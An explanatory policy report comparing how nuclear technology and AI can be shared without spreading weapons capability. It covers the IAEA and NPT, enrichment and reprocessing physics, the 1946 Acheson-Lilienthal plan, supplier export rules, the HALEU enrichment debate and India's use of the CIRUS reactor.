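# Sharing the Benefits of Nuclear Technology and AI Without Spreading Dangerous Capability

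## What it means to share a technology and withhold its dangerous part

Since the 1950s, governments have tried to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as electricity and cancer treatment, without spreading the means to build nuclear weapons. Governments and companies now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence (AI). Many countries want the economic and scientific gains that AI may bring, but the same systems could help someone attack a computer network or develop a biological weapon. Separability is the degree to which a giver can share a technology's benefits without sharing its dangerous capability.

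Niger is a simple nuclear example. It opened its first radiotherapy centre, in Niamey, in 2021, after more than a decade of preparation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful nuclear uses and inspects for military ones. *Advancing Cancer Care in Niger*, an IAEA publication, reports that the centre began with a cobalt-60 machine and that more than 32 of its doctors, physicists, technologists and nurses have taken part in IAEA training. Cobalt-60 is a radioactive form of cobalt whose gamma rays kill tumour cells. It can also kill a person who opens its container, but no amount of it can sustain the chain reaction that a nuclear bomb needs, and running the machine does not teach anyone how to make bomb material. The IAEA has since helped Niger obtain a linear accelerator, which produces its beam with electricity and needs no radioactive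 source.

A state can receive an isotope for cancer therapy without coming any closer to a bomb. The AI counterpart might be an application that reads medical scans, a login to a model that runs in another country, an allowance of cloud computing, or the model itself. These options would give the recipient very different capabilities.

### The bargain behind the IAEA and the NPT

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953, and the IAEA's statute opened for signature in October 1956. Under that statute, the agency should both enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity" and ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not further any military purpose.

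A member that wants help with a project such as a research reactor submits it to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board considers whether the project is feasible and safe, whether the member could find the money and equipment elsewhere, and the special needs of poorer regions. If the Board approves, the member signs an agreement not to use the help for any military purpose and to accept nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspection that should reveal any diversion of nuclear material. Inspectors can then examine the plant's design, check its operating records, and visit the places and people they need to account for the material. When they find a breach, the Board reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the member still fails to correct it, the Board can cut off the help and call for the return of what the member received.

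The agency's 1956 statute already singled out the chemical processing of used reactor fuel, which can yield plutonium for weapons, for closer control. The agency may approve the method a recipient uses and may require the recipient to deposit any surplus with the agency so that no stockpile builds up.

Under the statute alone, a state owed inspections only if it sought the agency's help or agreed to nuclear safeguards with a supplier. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of July 1968, whose text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes, closed most of that gap for states that joined. Parties without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them and accept nuclear safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. Every party agrees to require nuclear safeguards when it exports nuclear material, or equipment specially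 designed to process or produce it, to states without nuclear weapons.

In return, the parties keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others develop it agree to do so. Article IV sets out these terms, but governments still dispute its scope. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep their weapons for the time being. They agree not to transfer them to anyone and, like all other parties, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

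Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is less famous but closer to the problem of AI. In the 1960s, some engineers hoped to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions. Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from handing over nuclear explosive devices or control over them, but Article V promised the other parties the benefits of peaceful explosions, under international observation and at a price that excluded research and development costs. The supplier would keep control of the device until it exploded, and the customer would get the harbour or canal. Nothing came of the offer, but it described a way to sell the use of a technology without handing it over, which is how most people now get access to AI.

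The inspection side of the bargain operates on a large scale. In 2024 the IAEA applied nuclear safeguards in 190 states and reached conclusions about 175 of them; the other 15 still had the original version of a simplified protocol for states with very little nuclear material. The helping side is harder to judge. WAM's *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Mariano Grossi, told its General Conference in September 2026 that training, capacity building and technology transfer were "indispensable" for a level playing field. DevelopmentAid's *IAEA's Rays of Hope expands cancer care worldwide* says that the agency's cancer programme, Rays of Hope, has delivered more than 90 pieces of equipment since 2022, including ten linear accelerators, and that over 100 countries have joined it. Ten accelerators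 are few for that many countries. Niger's only public radiotherapy centre serves 24 million people, and the Islamic Development Bank had to finance its accelerator. Niger lacked money, machines and trained staff; nobody was withholding cancer treatment from it on security grounds.

The bargain is under political strain. The parties' 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Diplomats quoted anonymously in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* blamed a dispute over Iran. The US delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Every treaty obligation remains in force, but the failure suggests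 that the parties disagree about who is keeping the bargain.

### What there is to hand over in AI

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they repeatedly have the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text and adjust the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Some of the largest known training sets held more than 15 trillion tokens, which *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) estimates is equivalent to about 128 million books.

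Compute is the processing power that this takes. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications of the sort a chip performs. A common rule of thumb puts the training bill at six operations per weight per token. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, then needs

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Running a finished model to get answers is called inference, and it takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP in this example. The model would have to process about 45 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training did. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket drive. Leading models can be much larger, but they are still far cheaper to copy than to train. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate of $78 million for the compute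 that trained GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They add that using more compute during inference also improves results on tasks such as mathematics, so a recipient's computing power still matters after training.

Fine-tuning is a short additional round of training on a smaller, selected dataset. A health ministry could use it to improve a model's Hausa or its knowledge of local diseases, but someone else could use it to undo the training that makes the model refuse certain requests. Refusals are one of the model safeguards that limit what a user can get, along with filters, monitoring and account checks.

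How well those limits hold depends on where the model's weights are stored. With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's servers. People use it through an application, or programmers connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. The provider can monitor this traffic, refuse requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

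### GovAI's three things to share

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, define international benefit-sharing as efforts to "support and accelerate" access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits. They sort the options by the stage at which sharing happens.

At the earliest stage, a giver shares development resources: compute, technical talent, data, and information about how developers train their models. At the next stage, it shares access to finished systems through applications, APIs or openly released models. At the last stage, it shares financial proceeds, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue. In a summary of the same work, Clare, Manning and Dennis also mention a global fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally.

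This classification is a useful guide to what people mean when they call for benefit-sharing, but it was not designed to separate safe forms of sharing from dangerous ones. It counts both a scan-reading application and a downloadable frontier model as "access", though the downloadable model gives away nearly everything the application withholds. Sharing money transfers no AI capability unless the recipient spends it on chips.

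The same paper identifies three motives behind the calls. The first is economic growth. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI might raise productivity in poor countries or help fund aid to them. But many of these people might not benefit, since roughly a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access and only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. The second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical. A leading state may offer AI to win partners and markets, to spread defensive tools against cyberattacks and pandemics, or, as in the nuclear bargain, to draw others into safety agreements by making access conditional on joining.

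These motives conflict, which affects what a supplier can withhold. A country that cares about growth may be content with cheap hosted access. One that wants self-determination will worry that a foreign government can switch that access off, and will ask for its own compute, training and models, which a cautious supplier is least willing to share. Clare and colleagues observe that a supplier with geopolitical aims may see the recipient's dependence as an advantage. Even sharing meant to calm rivalry can increase it. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling work in which a technology transfer narrows the gap between leader and laggard, and so encourages the laggard to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

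There is also a case that deliberate sharing is unnecessary, because the market seems to spread access fairly well wherever people have electricity, a connection and a suitable device. Clare and colleagues note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that API prices are falling fast. Dennis and colleagues found that, as of January 2025, OpenAI excluded only seven UN member states and some conflict-affected parts of Ukraine from ChatGPT. But the market does much less to spread compute or expertise, and companies have little commercial reason to share their profits.

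### Five tests of separability

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the comparison. Critics most often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private firms do much of the development, that experts disagree about the risks, and that the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself informative.

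The complaint is also weaker when AI is compared with nuclear technology as a whole, which includes medicine and power generation as well as warheads. The question is then whether the dangerous part can be separated from the rest. That question can be divided into five narrower ones, which were chosen and ordered for this report.

1. Is the dangerous part a distinct step? A country can run a power reactor on fuel it buys abroad and leave enrichment, the process that can also produce bomb-grade uranium, to its supplier.

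2. Is the rest useful without it? The radiotherapy centre in Niamey treats patients although Niger has no enrichment plant.

3. Does the dangerous part need a scarce input? Several of the proposals that Hatz reviews would control advanced AI chips much as governments control fissile material, because so few companies can make them.

4. Can anyone detect diversion? An inspector who weighs a store of uranium can find that some has gone, whereas a thief who copies a file of weights leaves the original where it was.

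5. Does the separation last? A supplier that refuses to sell a plant, or to release a model, holds the capability back only until the other side builds its own or finds another seller.

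## How the nuclear fuel cycle separates power from weapons material

Reactors and bombs depend on uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction but makes up only 0.711% of natural uranium. About 99.3% is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. The two are isotopes, forms of one element whose atoms have different numbers of neutrons. They behave alike in chemical reactions, so a state that wants a higher concentration of uranium-235 has to separate atoms that differ in mass by little more than 1%. Few states can do this, and much of nuclear export control depends on that difficulty.

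### From the mine to spent fuel

A mining company digs up uranium ore and mills it into a concentrate. A conversion plant turns the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, a fuel plant makes the enriched uranium into rods, and a reactor runs on the rods for several years. The operator then stores the spent rods and can eventually bury them or send them to a reprocessing plant, which dissolves them and extracts the plutonium that formed inside.

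In an ordinary power programme, material fit for a weapon can leave the fuel cycle at two points, the enrichment plant and the reprocessing plant. Ore, concentrate, fresh fuel and spent fuel would all have to go through one of those plants before their material could be used in a weapon.

Most power reactors use ordinary water as a coolant and need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. The Canadian Candu design is an exception that runs on natural uranium, according to World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. The IAEA classifies uranium below 20% uranium-235 as low-enriched and uranium at 20% or more as highly enriched, which it treats as material a state could use directly in a weapon. Weapons designers prefer about 90% or more.

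### How much of the work is already in reactor fuel

Modern enrichment plants use centrifuges, whose rotors spin uranium hexafluoride at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more (Holdren, *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, 2026). The slightly heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. The richer gas goes to the next machine, and the poorer gas returns to the previous one. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them.

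Engineers measure the effort needed to enrich uranium in separative work units (SWU). One SWU is a kilogram of separative work, though it is not a quantity of uranium. MIT course notes treat the cost of enrichment as directly proportional to the number of SWU required.

Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of feed and turns out P kilograms of product and T kilograms of depleted waste, which engineers call tails. The uranium-235 makes up fractions x_F, x_P and x_T of these three streams. If the plant loses no material, then

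F/P = (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T), and T = F − P.

The separative work W is

W = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F),

where V is the value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)].

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets closer to either pure isotope. W is the total value of the two streams that leave the plant minus the value of the stream that entered.

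Take a plant that starts with natural uranium, leaves 0.3% of uranium-235 in the tails, and makes 1 kilogram at 90%. It needs about 218 kilograms of feed. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so

W = 1.758 + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU.

The plant does most of this work early. The table follows the same job through intermediate levels, with the tails at 0.3% throughout.

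| Uranium-235 reached | Uranium still in process | Share of the 193 SWU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0% |
| 4% | 24 kg | 66% |
| 5% | 19 kg | 71% |
| 10% | 9.2 kg | 83% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 100% |

Holdren also finds that enriching uranium to 5% takes 71% of the effort needed to reach 93%, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation likewise estimates that reaching 20% takes about 90% of the effort. The early stages take the most effort because they remove the most material, as the second column shows. By 4%, the plant has discarded about 194 of the original 218 kilograms, and between 20% and 90% it has fewer than four kilograms left to remove.

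A country that imports fuel enriched to 4% has thus bought about two-thirds of the separative work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. It can build on that work only if it has an enrichment plant, in which case it has much less left to do than the gap between 4% and 90% suggests. The risk of selling the fuel therefore depends heavily on whether the buyer has such a plant, which is why suppliers have been far more willing to sell fuel than enrichment plants.

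An enrichment plant is hard to make safe because the same machines can produce uranium for reactors or for weapons. The process uses the same gas and the same principle at every enrichment level, and low-enriched uranium can be enriched further. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, points out that weapons uranium would have to come from plants specially designed to reach at least 90% enrichment. Operators do arrange commercial plants for low enrichment, and inspectors could notice a rearrangement. Iran had reached 60% before the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025, according to leaked IAEA information that Holdren cites.

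Keeping an enrichment plant small does not solve the problem either, because a plant too small to fuel a power reactor can still be large enough to make weapons material. Holdren estimates that a large power reactor needs about 20,000 kilograms of 5% fuel a year. Producing it takes about 146,000 SWU, the annual output of about 2,900 modern Western centrifuges. Before the strikes, Iran's total enrichment capacity was between 60,000 and 100,000 SWU a year, too little to fuel its single power reactor. Holdren nevertheless concludes that this capacity must be assumed to have been partly a weapons option.

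### Plutonium and the reprocessing plant

Any reactor that contains uranium-238 makes plutonium, whether or not its operator wants any. An atom of uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, becomes uranium-239, and decays over hours and days into plutonium-239, which can sustain a chain reaction. Some of this plutonium splits inside the reactor and adds to its power. The rest is still in the fuel when the operator unloads the reactor.

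A nuclear power programme produces plenty of plutonium, but the plutonium is dispersed through intensely radioactive spent fuel and stays out of reach as long as the country has no reprocessing plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that plutonium makes up about 1% of a power reactor's spent fuel. If a reactor discharges roughly the 20,000 kilograms of fuel that Holdren's example takes in each year, that is about 200 kilograms of plutonium a year. The Center also reports that the IAEA assumes eight kilograms to be enough for a first weapon. These figures are inconsistent with the Center's argument that power reactors are not a major proliferation threat because enough plutonium for a bomb would take a very long time to accumulate.

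Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so a reprocessing plant can separate them chemically instead of sorting isotopes by mass. The work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. Holdren considers the technology more demanding, more dangerous, and harder to conceal than enrichment. As with enrichment, though, the civilian and military versions of the step are largely the same, because plutonium separated for new reactor fuel could also be used in a weapon.

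A supplier has to consider both routes to weapons material, uranium enrichment and plutonium production. Candu reactors run on natural uranium, so a country that uses them does not need to enrich their fuel, but they still produce plutonium. India took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion from CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied research reactor that also ran on natural uranium.

Nuclear power can be generated without reprocessing, and most of the separation between power and weapons material depends on this. Fresh uranium has usually been cheaper than recycled fuel, so a country loses little by leaving the plutonium in its spent fuel. American advocates now disagree about whether that will remain true. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Scaling Initiative Unites Nuclear Energy Leaders and Experts* (2026) announces a campaign for burying spent fuel intact, on the grounds that reprocessing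 is expensive, complicates waste disposal and brings weapons-usable plutonium into the fuel cycle. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Recycling Has Reached a Prime Moment* reports on a think-tank assessment of April 2026, which argues that the old obstacles of cost, waste and proliferation risk have shifted enough to justify commercial recycling in the United States. The assessment's lead writer has a commercial interest in the answer, since she directs fuel-cycle technology at Oklo, a reactor company, and is designing the recycling plant it plans in Tennessee. If recycling did become a normal part of generating power, suppliers would find it harder to describe reprocessing as unnecessary for a peaceful programme.

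### Why isotopes are the easy case

Isotopes for medicine and research are much easier to share. The cobalt-60 in Niamey's first radiotherapy machine cannot be processed into weapons material, and neither can the radioactive tracers that doctors use to follow a substance through the body.

Producing medical isotopes is slightly harder to separate from weapons material than using them. Production can require a research reactor and uranium to fuel it, and GAO, the US government's audit office, lists medical isotope production among the civilian needs for enriched uranium. A country that insists on producing its own isotopes may therefore ask for a reactor and its fuel. But a supplier can keep the reactor and fuel at home and export only the finished isotopes.

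### How American advisers sorted safe from dangerous in 1946

The United States made the first official attempt to draw this line. In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, asked consultants led by David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, how an international body might control atomic energy. According to the Nuclear Policy 101 lecture notes *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, the main author of the resulting report was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs.

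The consultants thought control was possible because uranium was the only natural substance that could start a chain reaction, and they believed it occurred in high concentrations only under very special geological conditions. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* observes that the problem would be vastly harder if anyone could get atomic energy from clay or iron. The consultants were right about the physics but too hopeful about the geology, and prospectors later found far more uranium than planners had expected.

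*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected two simpler schemes. One would have left every plant in national hands and relied on inspectors, but the consultants did not believe that inspectors could give reasonable security against a government that controlled its own plutonium. The other would have given an international agency a monopoly over the whole field, which the report said "would be hard to live under", and the irritation might lose the plan its support. The report proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority should own and run the dangerous activities, and that nations and companies should be free to pursue the safe ones.

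An activity counted as safe if, with minimal supervision, it was physically incapable of contributing to a weapon, whatever its operators intended. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved any one of three problems: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quantity and quality, or making these into a weapon. The consultants therefore called uranium mining dangerous, even though a miner would still have to solve the other two problems to make a bomb.

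| Safe, and open to nations and companies | Dangerous, and for the international authority |
|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for science, medicine and industry | Prospecting, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium |
| Small reactors for research and isotope production | Enriching uranium |
| Power reactors that burn "denatured" fuel, under some supervision | Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it |
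| | Research on atomic explosives |

The consultants called tracers "perhaps the clearest case" and saw no reason to restrict them. They described power reactors as a more marginal case.

The consultants also noticed that the safe activities depended on the dangerous ones. Someone had to enrich the uranium or breed the plutonium that a safe power reactor would burn, and the plants that did so would also generate electricity. They estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so roughly half of all atomic power would have to remain an international monopoly. The scheme separated safe from dangerous activities by who carried them out, and nobody had found a way to run the industry without the dangerous ones.

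### What denaturing could and could not do

The power reactors qualified as safe only because of denaturing. Denaturing uranium-235 or plutonium meant mixing in another isotope of the same element that would spoil the material for weapons but leave it useful in a reactor. The added isotope had the same chemistry, so nobody could remove it by ordinary chemical methods. The consultants estimated that a state that seized the fuel of one such reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons.

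The press made more of denaturing than the consultants had intended, partly because secrecy rules kept the technical facts out of print. On 9 April 1946, twelve days after releasing the report, the State Department (1946) published a clarification by a group of Manhattan Project scientists that included Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg. They wrote that a system of control based solely on denaturing could not provide adequate safety. In some cases the added isotope would make a weapon much less effective but still possible.

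The scientists also estimated that a state that had to build separation plants and then process enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably need between one and three years. If the plants already existed, it would need only some months. Other governments should therefore not count on denaturing for even a year's warning unless they had good reason to believe that no such plants existed. The separative-work table shows the same dependence, since diluted uranium is a strong barrier only against a state without an enrichment plant.

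Denaturing has largely worked for uranium, and low-enriched reactor fuel is in effect denatured uranium-235, but it failed for plutonium. Nuclear Policy 101 explains that the consultants had expected plutonium from power reactors to contain too many unwanted isotopes to be usable in a weapon. American designers later proved otherwise, and in 1997 the US Department of Energy stated publicly that even an unsophisticated state could build a weapon from such plutonium. That discovery is why reprocessing has remained a sensitive technology for civilian as well as military fuel.

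The consultants had half expected something like it. They wrote that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and that an agency unable to re-examine it would deserve no confidence. They wanted the Authority to do its own research and development, partly so that it would understand the field well enough to recognise misuse. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls for a founding charter that would define the clearly safe and clearly dangerous activities and set up a procedure for reclassifying activities as knowledge changed. The consultants expected this to be one of the hardest parts of the charter to write. They could not say which changes should need the consent of individual governments, which could go to a body such as the Security Council, and which the Authority's own staff could make.

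They also wanted violations to be easy to see. If only the Authority could lawfully run an enrichment plant, any national plant would be a warning, without proof of what its owner intended. The Authority would keep its stocks small, diluted where possible, and spread among countries, so that a government that seized them would alarm other countries long before it had many weapons.

The plan was never carried out. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of it to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. The later system kept much of the plan's division between dangerous and safe activities but dropped international ownership. Nations may own enrichment and reprocessing plants and submit them to inspection, which is close to the arrangement the consultants had thought inadequate. The later system also mostly stopped treating mining as dangerous, and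 the standard nuclear safeguards agreement exempts material that is still in mining or ore processing.

### How export rules followed the physics

Because no international body owned the dangerous plants, the countries that could export them were responsible for withholding them. Their basic duty comes from Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets a condition on exporting equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear material but does not list the items. Two exporters could therefore read the phrase differently, and the one with the narrower reading would win the contract.

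A group of nuclear suppliers began meeting in 1971 under Claude Zangger, a Swiss official, to agree on which exports required safeguards. In 1974 the Zangger Committee published its "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for nuclear safeguards. The list covers reactors and their main components, plants for fuel fabrication, enrichment and reprocessing, and the special equipment inside those plants.

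India's nuclear explosion in the same year persuaded the main exporters that inspection was not enough for some items. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its own guidelines, with a similar trigger list, in 1978. Under the guidelines, suppliers could sell a reactor under safeguards but should exercise restraint over enrichment and reprocessing, even if the customer would accept inspectors. The group later made safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities a general condition of supply. It also drew up a second list for dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools, that have ordinary industrial uses as well.

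In 2011 the group replaced its vague instruction to show "restraint" with criteria for enrichment and reprocessing transfers. The customer should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it fully, and should not be the subject of an IAEA finding that it has breached its safeguards obligations. It should have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, or, for the time being, an approved regional arrangement. That alternative accommodated Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other. The customer must also promise the supplier not to use what it receives for explosives or pass it on without consent.

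Under the guidelines, suppliers should, if they can, provide enrichment equipment in a form that the recipient cannot copy, which the industry calls a "black box". This applies even to a customer that meets all the criteria. The recipient can operate the plant and sell its product without learning how to build another. Suppliers should also seek a commitment that the plant will not produce uranium enriched above 20% without their agreement. The 1946 consultants would have withheld the whole plant, but under the 2011 criteria suppliers can share the use of a plant while withholding the knowledge of how to build one.

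These guidelines are political commitments that each member applies through its own export laws. They do not bind anyone outside the group, and they could not stop centrifuge designs from spreading through theft and smuggling.

Suppliers also tried to make the sensitive plants unnecessary. Holdren notes that under the agreement by which Russia supplied Iran's reactor at Bushehr, Russia delivers the fuel and takes it back after use. Russia therefore does the enrichment, and the plutonium leaves Iran in the spent fuel. Technically, this separates power from weapons material about as completely as a power reactor allows. Iran still did not give up enrichment, and one possible motive, according to Holdren, was to protect itself in case Russia stopped the deliveries. To reduce that fear for other customers, the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019. Members can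 buy from it if their normal supply fails for political reasons.

The United States has sometimes asked a customer to renounce enrichment and reprocessing altogether. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires a cooperation agreement with a country before the United States exports reactors or fuel there. An ordinary agreement requires American consent before the partner enriches or reprocesses material that came from the United States or passed through American equipment, but it does not restrict what the partner does with other material. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory, whatever the source of the material. American officials came to call this the "gold standard".

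The Emirates have since built four South Korean reactors at Barakah, which supply about a quarter of their electricity. This shows that a country can have a substantial nuclear power industry without enrichment or reprocessing plants. Taiwan made a similar commitment not to build such plants in 2014, but most other U.S. partners have not, and Saudi Arabia has sought an agreement that does not rule out enrichment. The Emirates' agreement lets them ask for new terms if the United States offers better ones to another state in the Middle East.

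### The dispute over fuel just under 20%

All these arrangements assume that reactor fuel is unfit for weapons without further processing. A new generation of reactors has put that assumption in doubt, because many of their designers want to use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 10 and 20% uranium-235. A higher concentration allows a smaller core and less frequent refuelling, and most designers favour 19.75%, just under the 20% legal limit for low-enriched uranium.

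In *Science*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued that the 20% enrichment line was never a technical boundary, though the industry treats it as one. They traced it to 1954, when the United States was preparing to export research reactors and asked its Los Alamos weapons laboratory which fuels would be safe to send. The US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched below 10% was unusable in a weapon in any quantity, but that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% had "weapon significance" if a state had enough of it. The Commission therefore allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20%, but only in small amounts.

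The Commission later dropped that condition. Security rules it developed after a mid-1960s study exempted any quantity of uranium enriched to below 20%, and its successor adopted the same threshold in 1979. Kemp and colleagues could not fully explain the change because the details remain classified. They suggest that it seemed harmless at the time because only research reactors used such fuel, each held too little to matter, and planners expected an industry running on plutonium, which would have been a far greater worry.

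Many of the new power reactors would each hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms of uranium fuel. Using open sources, the group estimated that uranium enriched above about 12% could serve in a practical weapon, and that a single reactor might contain enough for one. They recommended limiting the enrichment of power-reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12%. If reactors used more highly enriched fuel, they said, operators should guard significant quantities as strictly as highly enriched uranium, with security that prevents theft rather than only detecting it early. They also called for a new study by weapons-laboratory experts, with an independent review.

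Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 10% takes 83%. A 10% limit on fuel would therefore make only a modest difference for a state that already has an enrichment plant. Kemp and colleagues are chiefly concerned with a state or terrorist group that has no such plant. If they are right, HALEU would give it material it could use in a weapon without further enrichment, and keeping fuel separate from enrichment would no longer offer protection.

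Cosgrove and Read (2024) replied in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* that the argument for a practical weapon was unconvincing in several respects. They also thought it was the wrong way to set a limit. They wanted regulators to weigh the risk against the useful reactors that a lower ceiling would rule out, a loss they considered "real and meaningful". Two years later, Holdren also regarded an explosive at 20% enrichment as possible in theory but hardly practical, because of the mass of uranium it would need.

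The American Nuclear Society (2024), the main US professional body in the field, relied more on experience. It wrote that research reactors around the world have used such fuel for over 60 years with no evidence that anyone tried to divert it, and that making a weapon from some of the new fuel forms would be extremely complex or even impossible. It objected to the idea of the United States changing an international definition on its own, and called the article's warning that some countries would be "only days away from a bomb" inflammatory and unsupported.

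The critics are right on that last point, since the article gives no timetable to justify "days". Their appeal to experience is weaker, because it comes from reactors that held small amounts, and the Atomic Energy Commission had allowed the exports on the condition that amounts stayed small. Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* reports a similar reply from three of the *Science* authors. They wrote that the IAEA's standards date from a time when only research reactors used the fuel, and that the United States had set the original limits through its own early studies and could reasonably do so again.

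Both sides wanted the government to examine the risk. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American weapons stockpile and works against proliferation, responded in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (Hruby, 2025). Hruby, then head of the agency, said it was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. She named reactor type, fuel quantity and fuel form as important factors alongside enrichment. Together these factors describe the risk more accurately than any single percentage, but a percentage is easier to use as a rule because inspectors can measure it and governments can agree on the result. Edwin Lyman, who co-wrote the *Science* article, has continued to press for a threshold based on quantity. His *Development of a Category I Quantity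 for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) argues that nobody has adequately considered what a move to this fuel would mean for terrorism and proliferation.

The US Department of Energy is already allocating HALEU. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) describes the third round of conditional allocations, for a nuclear-powered mission to Mars and a small reactor for the Air Force. According to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), the agency's nonproliferation office dilutes surplus weapons uranium into HALEU for industry and helps negotiate the agreements that allow American nuclear exports. Kemp and colleagues had asked for a quick decision because companies were choosing their fuel. Each reactor that a company designs for 19.75% enrichment makes a later limit of 10 or 12% more expensive to impose.

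## When civilian nuclear help fed weapons programmes

India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor at Trombay, near Mumbai. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States the heavy water to run it, and both had obtained a promise of peaceful use. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) describes India as the only country to have exploded an atomic bomb made from materials it imported for peaceful purposes.

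### From a research reactor to a bomb

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with the CIRUS reactor, which started up in 1960. The design was well suited to making plutonium. Martin (1996), in *Exporting Disaster*, a report for an anti-nuclear campaign, notes that Canada modelled CIRUS on the NRX reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, which was intended to make plutonium for American weapons. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so India could fuel it from its own ore.

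The reactor also needed heavy water, in which deuterium, a heavier isotope, replaces ordinary hydrogen. A chain reaction in natural uranium works only if something slows the neutrons without absorbing too many of them, and heavy water does this much better than ordinary water. In 1956 the United States agreed to provide the heavy water. India had promised to use it only for research into atomic energy and its peaceful use, according to *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), an American diplomatic cable from the day of the test.

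Neither promise came with international inspectors. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn points out that IAEA nuclear safeguards did not yet exist when Canada sold the reactor. Instead, according to a declassified document in the National Security Archive, India's own Atomic Energy Commission would check the fuel elements once a year, and Canada could ask for a joint audit. The audit would cover only the plutonium from Canadian fuel, but the reactor would also hold Indian fuel, and the document acknowledges that nobody could tell which plutonium had come from which fuel. Canada also had the first option to buy, for peaceful uses, any plutonium that India did not want, so the terms assumed that India would keep some of it.

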